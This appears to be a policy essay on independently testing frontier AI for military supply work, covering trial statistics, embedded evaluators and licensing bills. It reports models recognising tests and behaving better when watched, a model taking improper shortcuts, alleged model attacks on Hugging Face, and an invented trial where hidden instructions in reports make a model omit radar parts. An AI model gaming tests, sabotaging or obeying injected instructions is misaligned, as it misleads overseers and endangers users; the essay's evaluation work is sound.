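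The engineers could affect the result without doing anything dishonest. Suppose a supply office uses a hosted model for a ten-day trial and orders the same number of parts each day. On the first two days, the model leaves out 2 percent of the parts. The company's engineers notice and change a setting, and the model leaves out 0.5 percent for the rest of the trial. The average over the ten days is 0.8 percent. If the engineers could fix such a fault just as quickly in a war, the trial was fair. But if the wartime system runs on a network where they can't see the orders, the supply office should expect something closer to 2 percent.

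Under a strict reading of the exception, the company could keep its servers running but couldn't assign its best engineers to watch the trial unless they would do the same in a war. Testers could make this limit easier to enforce by using accounts that look like everyone else's and requiring the company to record every change it makes.

The testers would also need their own record of the model's prompts and answers. Otherwise they might have to rely on logs from the company whose model they were testing. Running a copy on government servers would solve more of these problems, but the developer would have to agree to hand over the weights.

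The trial should include a period without access to the company's model, because an outage or a contract dispute could cut off the service, as the ban on Anthropic did. If a unit can no longer write a supply order by hand, that is a suitability problem even if the model is excellent.

### Models that recognize tests

A radar can't tell a test from a war, although its crew can and may try harder when a general is watching. An AI model can often recognize a test itself. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models hundreds of records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three main American developers in the study did better than its predecessors.

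A model that can recognize a test won't necessarily act differently in one, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that six models behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was supposed to measure changed the results a lot. A wrong description had the opposite effect from a correct one.

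*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34 percent of attempts at a task, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began by mentioning a benchmark of agents' behavior. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed. A change like Fable 5.2's would make a model look better behaved in tests than it is in ordinary use. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, so it shows that such a change can happen but not how common it is.

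Testers therefore can't just subtract a few points from every score, because they may not know whether the test made the model look better or worse. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, couldn't fully complete its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's awareness of being tested made the results too hard to interpret, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

Researchers have made some progress on this problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to act differently in tests, then altering its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals. A simpler option for the Pentagon would be to slip orders with known answers into a supply office's ordinary work. The Pentagon has plenty of real requests to copy, so its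 tests could be unusually hard to spot.

### What 3,000 perfect trials prove

Suppose a model processes 3,000 supply orders in a test and gets every one right. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000, but they can't rule out a rate just below that, which would mean almost 10,000 failures in 10 million uses.

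If a large number of trials produces no failures, the highest failure rate consistent with that result is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The table uses the exact formula.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95 percent confidence | Failures this would allow in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 percent | 1.4 million |
| 300 | 1 percent | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
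| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

Weapons testers often have to accept the top row. That may be fine for the radar, because the Army required a success rate of only 80 percent and will use a few hundred sets. A chatbot can quickly reach many more uses. The Department of War reports that 1.6 million people sent tens of millions of prompts through GenAI.mil in its first six months. If 10,000 failures each happened to a different user, more than 99 percent of users would never experience one and could honestly tell a surveyor that the model works.

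The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. A tester might reach 3,000 trials by running 100 orders 30 times each. If the model handles a particular order the same way every time, the test amounts to only 100 trials. The highest plausible failure rate is then about 3 percent, or 300,000 failures in 10 million uses.

Whether the trials resemble real use matters even more. Suppose all 3,000 test orders were typed, but a tenth of real orders are scans of handwritten notes. The test provides almost no evidence about those 1 million orders. If the model fails on 2 percent of them, it will make 20,000 mistakes, twice the limit that the test seemed to establish. The testers have to find out what people actually send, because a better formula can't correct for this.

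Whether 10,000 failures are tolerable depends on what goes wrong. The Army can tolerate 10,000 badly formatted travel forms, but not 10,000 wrong buildings on target lists. A perfect score on 3,000 trials might be enough for travel forms and far too little for target lists.

### Where AI is easier to test

Trials of an AI model are cheaper than field trials of a weapon. The Army could afford only 20 field trials of its radar because each one needed aircraft, a jammer and a crew. A computer might run 3,000 supply orders through a model overnight. When the model is updated, testers can run the same orders again and see which answers changed, whereas they can't repeat a night exercise with the same weather and equally tired soldiers.

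The tested model can also have exactly the same weights as the one in service, so testers mainly have to check that its instructions and settings match too.

The savings are smaller when a test involves people. To learn whether clerks catch missing parts, testers still have to recruit clerks, give them realistic work and check what they did. Automated trials can't replace this work, but they can show which kinds of orders cause trouble, so that the clerks spend their time on those.

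Faults that appear in service are also easier to fix in AI models. The Army had to modify Bradleys one at a time, while a developer can often correct a model for every user at once. DOT&E wants to build diagnostics into weapons software to find faults early, and to use data from contractors' tests and early use in the field. The same approach should suit AI models, which already run on computers that can record what they do.

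OpenAI has shown how limited use can work as a test. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how the company's staff tried out a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. The Pentagon could learn similarly from its first 500 clerks, but it would need to check a sample of their orders, because a clerk who doesn't notice a missing part won't report it.

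## What forms could independent testing of frontier AI take?

Several bodies could test frontier AI. Congress could expand the role of the Pentagon's test director, or the Pentagon could leave the testing to its own AI office. The work could also go to a civilian government evaluator such as CAISI, to outside evaluators who work inside the AI companies, or to private auditors licensed by the government. The history of weapons testing suggests judging each option by who appoints and pays the testers, who chooses the tests, and which records the testers can see. It also matters who receives the results, whether any decision has to wait for them, and who can edit the report.

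### METR's team inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

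Until recently, outside evaluators often got a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company's monitoring covers every place it uses a model. Apollo wants embedded access for itself, but its point about timing is good. The Air Proving Ground had the same problem in the 1950s, when it tested weapons that factories were already producing.

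Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR has worked under weaker terms. Anthropic held a veto over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, and it could remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment, which was heavily redacted. The narrower categories might have kept some of the evidence from being redacted, but Anthropic could perhaps have argued that much of it revealed how its models are built.

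The November assessment also suggests what a small team can do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR took no payment, though it was given free use of Anthropic's models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

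*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. The Pentagon's first independent test director also had ties to the industry he oversaw, having spent almost 30 years at a weapons company.

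Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and this objection seems more serious. A bank can't dismiss its examiner, and the President has to give Congress reasons for removing the Director. If Anthropic ended its arrangement with METR, the main penalty would be bad publicity.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The access is narrower than Altman suggested, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own as "not comparable" to an employee's.

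METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The agreement specifies which run METR examines but lets it set its own priorities within that run, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception.

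Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems. This work is useful but closer to developmental testing than to independent evaluation. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI has to approve Transluce's staff and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce plans to publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, so readers will at least know what Transluce couldn't examine.

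OpenAI's assessors have a harder time talking to employees than METR did at Anthropic. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to do so. None can read the company's internal messages on Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

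Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system failed for a week. To publish that, Apollo would have to find the failure in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer said.

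OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, although its agreement with Apollo bars redacting a finding just because it is unfavorable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction would probably cover experimental models like the ones California alleges attacked Hugging Face. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is a better audience than the managers responsible for the model, but the Pentagon and other customers won't see the complete findings.

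OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company had asked for time to fix problems before assessors published them. This is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use. But a delay does OpenAI very little harm, because Transluce's published terms don't require it to hold back a model. A major weapon program, by contrast, loses time if the Director's report is late.

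### Auditors with a government license

Both companies had pledged to work with outside evaluators when they joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but a pledge is easier to abandon than a legal requirement. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk and would set licensing requirements for those evaluators.

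*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that Politico published in October. Under that draft, evaluators could certify themselves. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that AI companies could pay them as long as the pay didn't depend on the results.

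Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This could happen even if everyone obeys the rule on pay, because an auditor who finds nothing wrong is more likely to get next year's contract. Licenses would keep out the least qualified auditors but would not change that incentive. Congress could do more by having the Commerce Department assign auditors and bill the companies.

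Anthropic's draft bill would also make it hard to act on an evaluator's warning. Evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. To block the model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which wouldn't defer to the department or the evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the risk would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or 50 people killed or seriously injured.

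The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

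Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies", and Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in areas such as company security. Anthropic, which the Pentagon has blacklisted, also has understandable reasons to want a judge between itself and the executive branch. It has said it will revise the wording on state laws.

Most of this dispute is about when the government can stop a company from offering a model to anyone at all. The Pentagon doesn't need a court's permission to keep a model out of its own supply offices, so Congress could require a test before military use without settling that dispute.

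In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature. Accountants can check a company's books against established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. It's also hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment benchmarks has learned to game them. A license could show that an auditor is qualified and solvent, but the auditor would still lack reliable ways to measure these risks.

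### Testers inside the government

CAISI has experience with the existing methods. It doesn't depend on AI companies for its budget, and its report on GLM-5.2 showed that it can work quickly. But it has no power over military purchases, and it needs a developer's cooperation to examine a model in depth if the weights aren't public. It would also need military partners to design realistic tasks, and staff with security clearances for classified ones.

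The Pentagon's AI office knows the contracts and could probably start testing soonest. However, it would be judging its own purchases while under orders to deliver new models within 30 days of their release. It seems better suited to the equivalent of developmental testing, working with the company to find and fix faults before a field trial.

The Director has the strongest legal protection, but Congress would have to extend the law to AI services and fund staff who understand them. After the 2025 cuts, hiring even 20 AI specialists would enlarge the office by almost half. Officials would complain about delays, with more reason than usual because a model can be out of date within months. The department's contracts would also have to require the developer to provide access to its data.

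The table assumes that Congress gives the Director the same powers over AI as over major weapons.

| Option | Who appoints and pays | Who chooses the tests | Access to records | Who hears the result | Does a decision wait? | Who can edit the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Director | President and Senate; public money | The services propose and the Director approves | Pentagon files | Secretary and Congress | Yes | The Director; the Secretary can add comments |
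| Pentagon's AI office | Secretary of Defense; public money | The office | Pentagon files and whatever contracts provide | Secretary, with briefings for Congress | Only if the Secretary requires it | Pentagon officials |
| CAISI | Commerce Department; public money | CAISI | What companies share | The government and sometimes the public | No | Probably Commerce Department officials |
| Evaluators inside companies | The company agrees to them; some take no pay | The evaluators, within an agreed scope | Internal records, with limits | The company and the public | No | The evaluators; the company can seek or require redactions |
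| Licensed auditors | The company would probably choose and pay | The auditors, within any federal standards | Depends on the law | Commerce Department, at least for imminent risks | Depends on the law; a court decides in Anthropic's draft | Depends on the law |

### A field test of one military job

A general safety evaluation might show that a model refuses to help build weapons, rarely deceives its users and resists most hijacking attempts. A supply officer would still not know whether tired clerks could use it to order the right parts. An Army test agency could find out with a trial like the one below, under a plan that the Director had approved. (The design and its results are invented.)

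| Part of the test | Design |
|---|---|
| Task | Turn a shift's maintenance reports, which call for 50 parts, into an order |
| Users | 40 clerks from ordinary units, each working five shifts with the model and five by hand, in random order |
| Adversary | A team playing the enemy alters reports in 40 of the 200 shifts with the model, hiding instructions to leave out power supplies for air-defense radars |
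| Measures | Parts missing from the order the clerk signs, with critical parts counted separately; time taken; how well clerks cope on an extra shift when the connection fails |
| Retest | After any change to the model, its system prompt or its filters, testers rerun stored reports and old attacks overnight; they repeat the field trial if the model omits 50 percent more parts than before or if an attack that used to fail now works |

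Suppose the clerks miss 4 percent of parts when they work by hand. With the model, they miss 1 percent on ordinary shifts and 8 percent when the enemy team has altered the reports. If a real enemy could alter the reports on one shift in ten, clerks using the model would miss 1.7 percent overall, less than half the rate by hand, and the Army would be tempted to adopt the model immediately.

Although the average error rate improved, the separate count of critical parts shows that 140 of the 160 radar power supplies called for in the altered shifts were never ordered. An enemy who altered the reports before an air raid could leave several batteries without working radars. The Army could still use the model for most parts and have clerks order the radar parts by hand.

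CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against hijacking too, but a test of the model alone can't show whether a clerk would notice the missing parts before signing the order. The field trial can also miss problems, because the enemy team can try only the attacks it thinks of, and a few hundred shifts are too few to reveal a model that sabotages one order in 100,000. Evaluators inside the company are more likely to find such rare sabotage, because they can examine training records and far more of the model's past work.

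The trial would take 440 eight-hour shifts, less than two years of one person's working time, which is a small amount of work for a tool with more than a million users. It would cover only one job, though. The 40 clerks could finish in 11 days if they all worked at once, but writing realistic reports with known answers might take months, so the first trial would probably miss the Pentagon's 30-day target. Later trials could be much faster, because testers could reuse most of the reports as long as they kept them from the developer.
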